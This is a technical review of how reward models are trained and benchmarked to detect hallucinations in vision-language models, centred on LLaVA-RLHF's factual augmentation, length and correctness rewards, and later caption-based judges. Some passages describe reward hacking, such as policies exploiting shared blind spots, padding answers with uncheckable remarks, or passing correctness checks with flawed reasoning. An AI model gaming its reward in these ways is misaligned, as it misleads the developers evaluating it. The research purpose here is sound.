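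Adding more crowdworkers would probably not remove this kind of difference between groups, since the members of each group agree with one another. The crowdworkers were not necessarily wrong, either, because experts may value different things in an answer. If the same holds for images, a developer who hires experts would get a different reward model and would need other evidence that it detects hallucinations better. Jha suggests that the choice of annotators affects reward models but did not train any to test this.

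### Ways to get better labels

**Clearer instructions** have the most direct support. After Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote their instructions, all three experts agreed on whether an answer was correct in 75% of cases, up from 61%. The share of comparisons between answers without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. If disagreements come from unclear definitions, as in the Apple example, rewriting the instructions is also the cheapest remedy. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate, though, because annotators may all be following the same questionable rule.

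Collecting several labels per pair and taking the majority gives more accurate labels when annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 81% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The same reward model, with a true accuracy of 74%, would match about 70% of these majority labels but only 65% of single labels. A score on a test set with majority labels is therefore not comparable to the 65% that Sun and colleagues report.

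If three annotators vote on each pair, 10,000 judgments cover only 3,333 pairs. Voting makes more sense for validation data. Sun and colleagues could have bought two more labels for each of their 500 validation pairs for about $330, at 33 cents per label. But if annotators are guessing at random on 62% of the pairs, the majority of three guesses is just as unpredictable as one. Developers could check for this by asking ten people to label the same small set of pairs. If all pairs are equally difficult, most will split about eight to two. If some pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, the obvious ones will be unanimous and the others will split nearly evenly.

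Test sets often exclude disputed pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students label each item and removed 15% for conflicting preferences, while Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons on which three experts gave three different verdicts or most saw no difference. The remaining labels are easier to defend, but this filtering also removes difficult cases. If one in three annotators misses a small hallucination, requiring unanimity would remove many of the pairs that could train a reward model to detect it.

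Papers **screen annotators** in several ways. *HREF* required them to get at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons right. *LPOI* (2025) asked people which of two answers about an image hallucinated less. It used those who had done best in earlier tests and paid them 25 cents a question. *PlaylistEval* made 10% of its items trivial and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one. These measures should exclude people who are not trying, but someone can pass a trivial test and still overlook a detail such as a cat's paws. A more relevant test would use pairs of answers in which one has a known, subtle hallucination near the end.

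**Highlighting** the differences between two answers may direct annotators' attention to the claims that matter. *PlaylistEval* underlined these differences, and a majority of its three annotators chose the intended answer in 147 of 152 pairs. It did not test the same task without underlining, so the effect of the underlining is unknown. Underlining would also help less with answers like the two about the cat, which differ in almost every sentence.

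**Machine assistance** can save annotators time but also adds errors. Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 to find answers likely to contain hallucinations, with instructions similar to those for human annotators. It raised many false alarms and missed many hallucinations that annotators found. Agreement was about 73% on the answers it selected and 70% on random ones. Zhang and colleagues chose human labels for MM-RLHF because GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers, but they expect to reduce costs later by combining human annotators with their trained reward model.

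Jha's text-only tests used three newer models, but these still reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when he swapped the order of the answers. They also agreed with the crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer who checks a model's labels only against crowdworkers' labels could therefore overestimate how well the model would satisfy experts.

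Jha also recommends publishing every annotator's label separately. He could not run his analysis on two of the four datasets he considered, because one contained only combined scores and the other had no items rated by more than one person. If LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 pairs had separate labels with anonymous worker IDs, other researchers could retrain the reward model without the busiest annotator's labels and see how many of its preferences change.

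## How is the reward model trained, and what do captions and known answers add?

Sun and colleagues used the 10,000 labeled pairs to train a reward model that scores new answers. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-SFT+, a VLM that also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-SFT+ has the same structure as LLaVA but was fine-tuned on better data, which combines 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations with about 122,000 examples based on human annotations. These examples are yes/no questions from the VQA-v2 dataset, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and captions from Flickr30k.

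### From an answer to a score

When a VLM writes text, it turns the vector for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. The reward model has the same layers but reads a finished answer, and its last step produces a single number:

r = w · h

Here h is the vector the network computes for the answer's last token, and w is a list of learned weights. In this kind of network, a token's vector can reflect only that token and what comes before it, so only the last vector can reflect the image, the prompt and the whole answer.

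Training minimizes the pairwise loss from the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of adjusting all 13 billion parameters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. Only A and B change, so training needs far less memory. They wanted to save memory because PPO requires several models at once, and they hoped to fit them all on one GPU.

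The reward model was trained on each pair once (one epoch), with the 500 validation pairs used to decide when to stop. More passes would probably have made it overconfident. Annotators often disagreed, so another person would have reversed many of the labels. A model trained repeatedly on the same pairs can memorize these labels, and to reduce the loss further it has to widen the gap between the two scores until the gap implies near certainty. Reinforcement learning would then optimize for differences that people barely noticed.

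This recipe was still in use in 2025, when *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* introduced a reward model for object hallucination. The model starts from PaliGemma, another VLM, adds a new linear layer, and is trained with LoRA for one epoch.

### Two models with the same ancestor

The policy is also a LoRA module on top of LLaVA-SFT+, according to Sun and colleagues' project page. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF, the policy and the reward model therefore start from the same weights and use the same kind of image encoder at the same resolution. If the encoder's output does not capture the lettering on a sign, the policy has to guess what the sign says, and the reward model has no better visual information for checking the guess. The two models also start with the same learned associations between objects. If LLaVA-SFT+ associates forks with plates of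 broccoli, a reward model built from it may do so too.

In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They attribute this to the poor match between image and text in the fine-tuned model.

The reward model can still catch some of the fine-tuned model's errors even though both started from the same model. Checking a claim can be easier than writing an accurate description. For example, one model correctly denied that a fruit store had apples, then included apples in its description of the same picture. The preference labels can also teach the reward model to use visual information that the fine-tuned model tended to ignore. The reward model is most likely to miss errors about details that the encoder doesn't capture, because neither advantage helps there.

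The reward model is a somewhat better judge for the smaller LLaVA-RLHF model because it can detect some details that the policy cannot. The policy has 7 billion parameters and uses lower-resolution images, which give about half as many patches, but Sun and colleagues trained it with the same 13-billion-parameter reward model.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger, in which a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, but it may share blind spots with the policy from the start.

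Developers of text chatbots had dealt with weak reward models by repeatedly collecting new human labels on the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive and doubted that more labels would necessarily make a reward model better at judging images. They instead used a larger model and sharper images, and gave the reward model written facts.

### Captions that only the reward model sees

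Sun and colleagues call this method factual augmentation. The plain reward model receives the image, the user's prompt and the answer. The augmented version also receives factual information, placed between the image and the prompt. For general questions about COCO images, this information is five human-written captions. For A-OKVQA questions, it is three rationales in which annotators explain why an answer is correct. Both datasets already included these texts, so Sun and colleagues did not have to pay for new ones.

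The reward model receives the facts both when it learns from the preference pairs and when it scores the policy's answers, because it wouldn't learn how to use them if it received them only for scoring. Pairs in which the losing answer contradicts a caption can teach it to score such answers lower. The pair about the cat on the couch would teach it less, because a caption such as "a white cat sleeping on a black couch" doesn't mention the paws.

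The policy never receives the captions. Users of the finished model will supply photographs without captions, so a policy that depended on them would fail. The reward model is used only during training, so it can safely depend on information available only for the training images.

### One wrong answer, scored twice

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a restaurant whose sign the policy cannot read clearly. The policy guesses "American Fast Food", but the captions include the text "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours".

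A plain reward model would have to judge the guess from the image. If the sign is also unclear to that model, "American" and "Mexican" will seem about equally plausible. Suppose it gives "American Fast Food" a score of 0.9 and "Mexican Fast Food" a score of 0.8. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a 48% chance that an annotator would prefer the correct answer. Reinforcement learning on these scores would slightly favor the hallucination.

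The augmented reward model can compare the answer with the caption. Detecting that "American" conflicts with "Mexican" is much easier for a language model than reading a blurry sign. In Sun and colleagues' diagram, the wrong answer scores 0.0. If "Mexican Fast Food" scored 1.5, the reward model would predict an 82% chance that an annotator would prefer it, and training would make the policy less likely to guess "American" here.

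The policy still can't read the sign. Over many such examples, it could learn to express uncertainty about unclear signs, to look for other evidence, such as the style of the building, or to guess "Mexican" more often. The captions make the score more accurate, but they don't determine which of these the policy learns.

The example also depends on a helpful caption. If all five captions had been something like "a restaurant with a large sign", the augmented reward model would have been as uncertain as the plain one.

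Sun and colleagues report only one validation accuracy for the reward model, 65%, without separate figures for the plain and augmented versions, so we can't tell how often captions help it choose the right answer. Their comparison of finished policies doesn't isolate the effect of the captions either, because their full method also includes rewards set by simple rules.

### Points for correct answers and deductions for length

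The training prompts for reinforcement learning include 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2. The A-OKVQA and VQA-v2 questions, about 31% of the total, have known answers, so a program can check the policy's choice without judging the image. A correct choice earns 2 points, a wrong or irrelevant one earns 0, and an unfinished answer loses 8. Sun and colleagues call these rules symbolic rewards.

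Another rule depends on length, because RLHF tends to produce longer answers, and Sun and colleagues found that these contain more hallucinations:

length reward = coefficient × (tokens in the answer / 896)

The number 896 is the maximum length of an answer. The coefficient depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Coefficient | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 896 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
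| General | −10 | −1.1 | −3.3 | −10 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 | −13.4 | −40 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +2.5 |

So a 300-token answer loses 3.3 points if the question is general and 13.4 if it asks for a detailed description, but gains 0.8 if it asks for complex reasoning. Sun and colleagues do not explain why they reward length for complex reasoning, but they may have wanted to leave room for the steps of an argument.

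These amounts are large compared with ordinary differences in reward scores. Suppose that the rules add points to the reward model's score and that two answers to a general question differ by 100 tokens. The longer answer loses an extra 1.1 points, so its score from the reward model must be at least 1.1 higher to compensate. That difference corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that an annotator would prefer it. For a detailed description, the extra loss is 4.5 points, and the required chance rises to about 99%. Training then strongly favors short descriptions, even when more detail would be accurate and useful.

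The 2 points for a correct choice correspond to a predicted preference of 88%. They outweigh any difference in the reward model's scores unless it scores the wrong answer much higher. But if these questions count as general, 179 extra tokens would cancel the 2 points. The deduction for an unfinished answer equals the length penalty on 717 tokens of a general answer.

Rules like these don't use a VLM, so they don't inherit blind spots from LLaVA-SFT+. But each measures only one thing. The length rule deducts as much for a true sentence as for a false one of the same length. The correctness rule checks the choice but not the explanation.

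In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example of a correct answer with a wrong explanation. A model counted four horses in a photograph, which matched the known answer, but it had missed a horse on the far left and invented a pink one behind the fence in the lower right corner. Sun and colleagues' correctness rule would give an answer like this full points. During one epoch of training, Lu and colleagues identified about 20,600 responses (8.9% of the total) that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

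### What captions leave out

A caption can confirm a claim, contradict it or not mention it. Five short captions cannot cover every object, color and position in a photograph, so most details go unmentioned. When the captions don't mention a claim, the augmented reward model has to rely on the image, as the plain one does.

We can estimate how many errors this leaves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, model an image as a set of N facts, of which a reference caption mentions m. If an answer has k errors, each about a different fact and placed at random, the probability that none of them concerns something in the caption is:

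(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with k factors in total

Suppose an image has 50 facts and the captions mention 10. A single error has an 80% chance of going undetected. If an answer contains three errors, the chance that all three go undetected is about 50% (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48).

The real chance is probably higher, because hallucinations are not random. People writing captions mention the most prominent things in a picture, which a VLM is also most likely to get right. They rarely mention a cat's paws or the number of oysters on a plate.

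This also weakens one of Lu and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that a caption with fewer facts makes the training signal weaker but doesn't change which answers score best, since any additional error still lowers the expected reward. That is true if every fact has some chance of appearing in a caption. But if captions never mention the position of paws, and the reward model cannot detect it from the image, errors about that position never lower the policy's reward, no matter how long training lasts.

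*RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for judging answers. If the rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate it and still receive full reward. A poor answer can also technically meet vague criteria.

A reward model could also make the opposite mistake and treat anything the captions omit as false. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports this problem in a test where a GPT model judged video descriptions against a reference caption without access to the video. When a description included correct details about a person's gestures and expressions that the reference lacked, the judge counted them as hallucinations and gave a very low score. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model is less exposed to this problem because it also receives the image. But if it relied heavily on the captions, the policy would learn to mention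 only what a typical caption mentions.

Every image used in training needs captions, rationales or a known answer. COCO photographs have them, but medical scans, screenshots and a company's own product pictures often do not. Supplying these facts is inexpensive only when they already exist, since captioning 50,000 new images with five captions each would mean paying people to write 250,000 captions.

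### Better references from stronger models

Several projects in 2026 avoided this expense by having a VLM write the reference. They also replaced the trained reward model with a general-purpose VLM that judges answers by following written instructions. Three of them tested how much the reference contributes by retraining the same policy with less information in the judge's input.

In ContextRL, Lu and colleagues gave the judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a full worked solution to each question instead of just the final answer. They first tested how well it detected flawed reasoning in 30,000 responses with correct final answers. It rejected 46% of them with no reference, 50% with the final answer, and 82% with the full solution. A 235-billion-parameter judge rejected 51%, 55% and 82% in the same three conditions. The smaller judge was almost as good as the larger one when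 both had the full solution, which suggests that more information can partly make up for a judge's smaller size.

The 82% is probably too high. Lu and colleagues selected the test responses from those that their judge had already rejected when given the full solution, which made the test easier for that setup. People inspected 1,000 of the responses and confirmed errors in 95.8%. But because all of the test responses were supposed to be wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often the judge would reject a sound answer.

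*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested whether reference captions help when training models to write long captions. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, scored captions from 0 to 10, either with a reference caption that the same model had written or with only the image. Both methods reduced hallucinations but made the policy leave out more facts. The omissions were worse without a reference, so the reference helped mainly by discouraging them.

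In a separate test on 160 images, the same judge looked for errors in captions from a trained model. It found an average of 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human-written reference and 0.97 without one. The reference apparently led it to flag claims it would otherwise have missed. Some of the additional errors may be false alarms, since human experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 judge decisions they checked.

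VCap also concerns captions. Its judge compares the policy's caption with a reference, lists facts that are missing or contradictory, and checks each one against the image. If the image contradicts the reference, the judge follows the image, so a mistake in the reference shouldn't count against a correct caption. It then scores the caption for correctness, completeness and writing quality. Lu and colleagues retrained the policy with a judge that saw no reference, and again with a judge that saw the reference but no image.

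The table compares the policies before and after training. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows. The first score for ContextRL is an average calculated from the results Lu and colleagues report for each benchmark.

| Project | Measure | Before training | Less information for the judge | Full reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextRL | Average of eight benchmarks | 61.8 | 64.7 (final answer only) | 66.7 |
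| ClaimDiff-RL | Caption accuracy and coverage (F1) | 69.5 | 65.8 (image only) | 67.9 |
| VCap | Caption quality on CapMAS | 77.9 | 77.7 (image only) | 81.5 |

The fuller reference helped in each case, by about two to four points. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, however, training with a single overall score made the policy worse, even with a reference. Results improved when the judge had to list the differences between the policy's caption and the reference, check each against the image, and count the errors in both. The score rose to 71.5 when the policy earned credit for making fewer errors than the reference, and to 69.3 when only its own errors counted. The judge could also mark both captions as correct, so a true detail missing from the reference did not lower the reward. A reference evidently helps more when the judge has to use it to check particular claims.

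The results on hallucination itself are less uniform. On CapMAS's factuality measure, the VCap policy scored 76.3 before training, 76.3 after training with an image-only judge, and 81.5 after training with the full judge, so the reference seems to account for the entire improvement. But on DecapBench's precision measure, the image-only judge produced more than half of the gain. In ContextRL, the full solution added only about one point on HallusionBench, which tests hallucination, but more than six on We-Math, which tests mathematical reasoning.

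In VCap's other comparison, the judge saw the reference but not the image, and factuality was 81.4, surprisingly almost the same as with both. If the reference is good, comparing two texts apparently provides most of the useful signal, as Sun and colleagues hoped when they gave their reward model captions. The image mattered more on DecapBench, where removing it lowered the average from 73.3 to 71.7.

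These experiments support the idea behind factual augmentation, but they don't show how much it helped LLaVA-RLHF. The judges were far more capable than a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. The references were also long captions or complete solutions, which contain many more facts than five short captions do. Even so, VCap's reward agreed with human rankings of captions on only 61% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues compared, where chance would give 50%. Those captions came from strong models, so many of the choices may have been close.

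The policy can also write a caption itself and be rewarded for both the caption and the answer. *Ground What You See* (2026) found that adding a caption reward raised a model's POPE score from 86.6 to 88.7 and its score on VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination in videos, from 48.6 to 50.8. On the hardest examples, the caption reward stayed low throughout training, so it did little to guide the model there.

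References written by VLMs remove the need for human captions but can bring back the problem of shared blind spots. In ClaimDiff-RL, the same model wrote the references and judged the policy's captions. If it misreads a sign while writing a reference, it may misread the sign again while checking the policy's claim. VCap used its trained policy to write new references, then retrained the original model using them. Factuality rose from 81.5 to 86.4, so the new references were useful. But if the old and new policies make the same mistake, it will not appear as a difference between their captions, and the judge would have to notice it without help from the reference.

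## How well do reward models detect hallucinated content?

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model matched 65% of its validation labels, but those labels reflect both hallucination and helpfulness, so the figure doesn't measure hallucination detection alone. Gunjal and colleagues measured detection directly in August 2023, a month before LLaVA-RLHF appeared. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, marks the inaccurate parts of each description, so they could check a reward model's output for every sentence. They argued that reinforcement learning can't produce a policy better than its reward model, so they tested the reward model first and left reinforcement learning for later.

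### Judging a description sentence by sentence

Gunjal and colleagues started from InstructBLIP, the VLM that had written the descriptions, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that predicts a category. The model reads the image and the whole description once. At the last token of each sentence, it estimates the probability that the sentence is accurate, inaccurate or a subjective interpretation ("analysis"). A sentence counted as inaccurate if any part of it was wrong or the annotator was unsure about it.

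They also trained a version that classifies the marked parts of sentences, and simpler versions that treat analysis as accurate. They trained on descriptions of 3,200 images and tested on descriptions of 800 others. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

| What the model classifies | Accurate or inaccurate | Accurate, inaccurate or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 79.2% | 71.4% |
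| Parts of sentences | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The results for parts of sentences are an upper bound, because the model received the annotators' boundaries between parts, which a new answer would not have. The 79.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated, so a model that called everything accurate would be right about roughly 70% of the text. The share of accurate sentences could be somewhat different.

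Another weakness of the two-category model was that it gave very high scores to analysis. A photograph can't disprove a remark about the vibrancy of urban life, so such remarks are easy to accept, and a policy trained on these scores could learn to fill its answers with remarks like this. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the three-category model to choose between descriptions.

### Picking the best of 64 descriptions

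In best-of-N sampling, a VLM writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one with the best score. Gunjal and colleagues scored a description by taking the negative logarithm of the reward model's probability that each sentence contains no hallucination, then averaging over the sentences. For three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is (0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.34. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

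People then marked the errors in the chosen descriptions of 50 new images. The next table shows the share of words that were accurate, leaving out analysis:

| VLM | Ordinary output | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| LLaVA | 80.5% | 83.4% | not tested |
| mPLUG-OWL | 47.6% | 70.7% | not tested |

For InstructBLIP, the hallucinated share fell by 55%, from 29% to 13%. When the reward model instead picked the worst of 64 descriptions, only 53% of the words were accurate. The reward model could therefore distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, even though it misclassified about a fifth of the sentences in the two-category test. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out when averaged over a whole description.

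The reward model also reduced hallucinations in LLaVA and mPLUG-OWL, though all of its training descriptions came from InstructBLIP. The paper's abstract reports a 57% reduction for mPLUG-OWL, but the published scores imply 44%. The evaluation used only 50 images, so the smaller improvement for LLaVA could be partly due to chance.

More samples bring diminishing returns. Choosing the best of 16 samples improved InstructBLIP by 11 points, while choosing the best of 64 added only 5 more and took four times as much computation. Gunjal and colleagues consider the method too slow for everyday use and suggest using the reward model for reinforcement learning instead.

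### Benchmarks made of pairs

Most later reward models score a whole answer, so researchers test them on pairs of answers. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher, and random scoring would get 50% of pairs right. This tests whether a model can rank two answers, but not whether it can find the error in either.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, assembled 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination, 183 general requests and 318 reasoning. The hallucination pairs come from three existing datasets:

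- POVID, whose developers inserted errors into correct descriptions
- RLHF-V, in which people corrected a model's answers
- RLAIF-V, in which a model judged how faithful answers were

To find difficult pairs among these and the general requests, they had four small VLMs judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three judgments. People then checked these pairs and discarded three quarters, for reasons such as wrong labels, blurry images and answers that differed only in style, which left 932 pairs. On average, the labels favor neither longer nor shorter answers.

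For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from tests of mathematics and college-level knowledge. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair of answers, and people verified it.

A judge can score far below 50% on the hallucination pairs because of how they were filtered. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for filtering, scored 19%. The benchmark contains only pairs that it had already misjudged, so this score doesn't mean that it would usually pick the wrong answer. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95%.

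Yasunaga and colleagues took a different approach in Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs in six areas. It has no separate category for hallucination. Errors about the image count in two of the areas:

- **General correctness** (623 pairs) compares long answers, such as detailed captions. One of the answers is correct, and the other contains a major error about the image, about the world or in its reasoning. Experts supplied the labels.
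- **Visual question answering** (1,200 pairs) compares a correct short answer with an incorrect one, such as a wrong number of objects. The labels come from the known answers in existing datasets.

In 2025, Hu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, released Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which also compares reward models with human labels. Its four tasks include image generation, image editing and reasoning. Much of it therefore tests whether a picture follows its instructions, so its overall score is a weak measure of hallucination in text. The chance baseline for the image-generation task is 53.2%, which is what a judge would score by always giving the more common verdict.

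### The best scores so far

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model is scalar, meaning it returns only a number. A generative judge instead writes an assessment that ends with a verdict or score. Developers can use a general-purpose VLM as the judge, as in VCap, or train one for the task.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the best recent scalar result on the hallucination pairs in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They left the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on one of its intermediate layers. Each training pair was a caption and a deliberately altered copy, with, for example, a blue fence in place of a red one. The table compares this model with generative judges and with *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter scalar model. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

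| Reward model | Type | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench, general correctness | Multimodal RewardBench, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative | 55.0 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 67.6 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative | 72.5 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 87.2 |
| *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* | Scalar | not available | 65.8 | not available | not available |
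| Li, Fan and colleagues, 32B | Scalar | 81.0 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 91.1 |

The generative judges in the table are from 2024, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest VLMs of 2026 could do. Researchers still use these older models as reference points.

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* has a higher macro accuracy, the unweighted average of VL-RewardBench's three categories, than the 2026 model: 70.0% compared with 64.9%. But this doesn't make it better at detecting hallucinations, as its two totals reveal. If g, h and r are its scores for general requests, hallucination and reasoning, then:

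(g + h + r) / 3 = 70.0

(183g + 749h + 318r) / 1,250 = 65.8

Combining these equations gives h ≈ 77.4 − 0.24r. If its reasoning score (r) is between 50% and 80%, its hallucination score (h) is between about 58% and 66%. The high average must then come from general requests, where it would score at least 70%. A developer choosing a reward model to reduce hallucination should therefore look at the hallucination pairs separately. The later reward models *BaseReward* (2025) and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) also used VL-RewardBench for evaluation.

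Training a VLM to write critiques improves its judgments, but the published gains start from a low baseline. Li, Wei and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, which is LLaVA-OneVision-7B with extra training in judging answers. The version that scores each answer separately reached 52.9%, 14.7 points above the original model, and the version that compares two answers directly reached 47.4%. Separate scoring was 9.1 points better on hallucination, perhaps because the model has to check each answer against the image instead of noticing which one sounds better. Direct comparison was better on reasoning, at 60.0%.

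In a more controlled comparison of the two formats on MMRB2, Li, Fan and colleagues' scoring layer averaged 59.9% across the four tasks, while the same Qwen3-VL model acting as a generative judge averaged 64.6%. The judge has to write an assessment for each order of the two answers, whereas the scoring layer needs only one pass over each answer. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may have to score hundreds of thousands of answers. Neither result shows which format is better at detecting hallucinations, because most of MMRB2 tests something else.

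Repeating a judgment and taking a majority vote is another way to use more computing, but it can lower accuracy. GPT-4o's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 60.3% with one judgment to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 when Li, Wei and colleagues went from one judgment to five. Voting makes the verdict a judge usually gives more likely to be the final one, even when that verdict is wrong. If a judge is right 40% of the time on a pair, a majority of five independent judgments is right only 32% of the time, and the benchmark's filter selected pairs of this kind.

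### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that reward models fail mainly at visual perception. They labeled the type of error in 895 response pairs and measured how often judges chose the wrong response for each type. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs with an invented or missing object. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of the pairs with a recognition error, which covers text, positions, scenes and faces. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was only 41.8%.

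The benchmark's selection method undermines this comparison. The perception pairs were chosen because four small VLMs had misjudged them, but the reasoning pairs were not filtered this way. We would expect higher error rates on the filtered pairs even if judges were equally good at both tasks. The stronger judges don't show a consistent difference, either. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on hallucination than on reasoning (72.5% vs. 64.2%), while GPT-4o did slightly worse (67.6% vs. 70.5%).

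Results on Multimodal RewardBench suggest the opposite. Its judges did best on short visual questions, where GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and less well on mathematics (67.6%) and programming (62.1%). But GPT-4o scored only 62.6% on general correctness, where many of the errors concern the image. A short answer has one claim to check, such as the number of cars, while a detailed caption may contain twenty, most of them true in both answers, and the judge has to find the one that decides which answer is better.

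Larger models improve more at visual perception than at reasoning. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% with 7 billion parameters to 55.9% with 72 billion, while its error rate on reasoning fell by an average of 6 points. Part of the drop in counting errors could again come from the filter, because the smaller version helped select the counting pairs.

### Ranking answers without the image

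A reward model can rank answers correctly without using the image. For example, it could learn from pairs like the one about the cat to score vague answers higher. This shortcut would fail once a policy started writing vague answers that contain false statements.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested for such shortcuts. They turned InternVL2-8B into a scalar reward model and trained a separate copy on each of three datasets: POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V supplied the labels. They tested each copy on held-out pairs from all three datasets, then repeated the experiment with the images removed. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset used for training:

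| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model trained and tested without images was almost as accurate as one trained and tested with them. Removing the images only at test time lowered the accuracy of the ordinary reward models by less than 3 points on average. Most of what they had learned was therefore available from the text alone.

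POVID's developers created the losing answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, which often added details irrelevant to the question. A reward model can reach 100% on these pairs by penalizing irrelevant details, whether or not they are true. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one example, the reward model ranked them incorrectly.

Length explains only a little of the effect. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Li, Wen and colleagues removed test pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, but the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so the models must have been using subtler patterns in the wording.

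These patterns don't carry over to other datasets. The ordinary reward models averaged 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on but 68.1% on the other two. One copy trained on POVID scored 47.8% on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary models were also 39.5 points more accurate, on average, on pairs that a text-only model ranked correctly than on pairs it got wrong. Some of that gap would exist without shortcuts, because wrong labels and confusing answers cause errors in both kinds of model, but almost 40 points is hard to explain if the ordinary models mostly relied on the image.

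Li, Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the ordinary one and use its mistakes to decide how much each pair should count:

weight = text-only loss / (ordinary loss + text-only loss)

Suppose the ordinary model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, which is a loss of 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is about 0.88. The pair that requires the image counts almost five times as much as the other. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so it doesn't slow the reward model down in use.

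This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the reward models more useful for best-of-64 sampling. In one test, InternVL2-8B answered the questions in MMHal-Bench, and GPT-4o rated the answers with access to the images. The average rating was 3.26 without selection, 3.43 with the ordinary POVID reward model and 3.71 with the improved one. The improvement over the ordinary model was smaller with VLFeedback (3.70 to 3.74) and RLHF-V (3.55 to 3.61). On MM-Vet, a broader test, selecting answers with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while selecting with the improved one raised it to 44.5.

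Sun and colleagues published no test of LLaVA-RLHF's reward model without images, so we don't know how much of its 65% came from the text. The two answers in each pair came from the same model, but they could still differ in length and detail.

Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. Multimodal RewardBench includes questions about photographs of people, such as whether someone is rich or poor, where "unclear" is the better answer. Li, Fan and colleagues trained their scoring layer on two versions of Qwen3-VL. It got 99.8% of these questions right with the 2-billion-parameter version and 18.7% with the 8-billion-parameter version. They found that this difference arose because the two models' scores varied with length in opposite directions. These questions alone made the smaller model look better overall (70.8% against 65.9%), although the larger one was better on the five categories the researchers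 use for comparison (65.8% against 60.2%).

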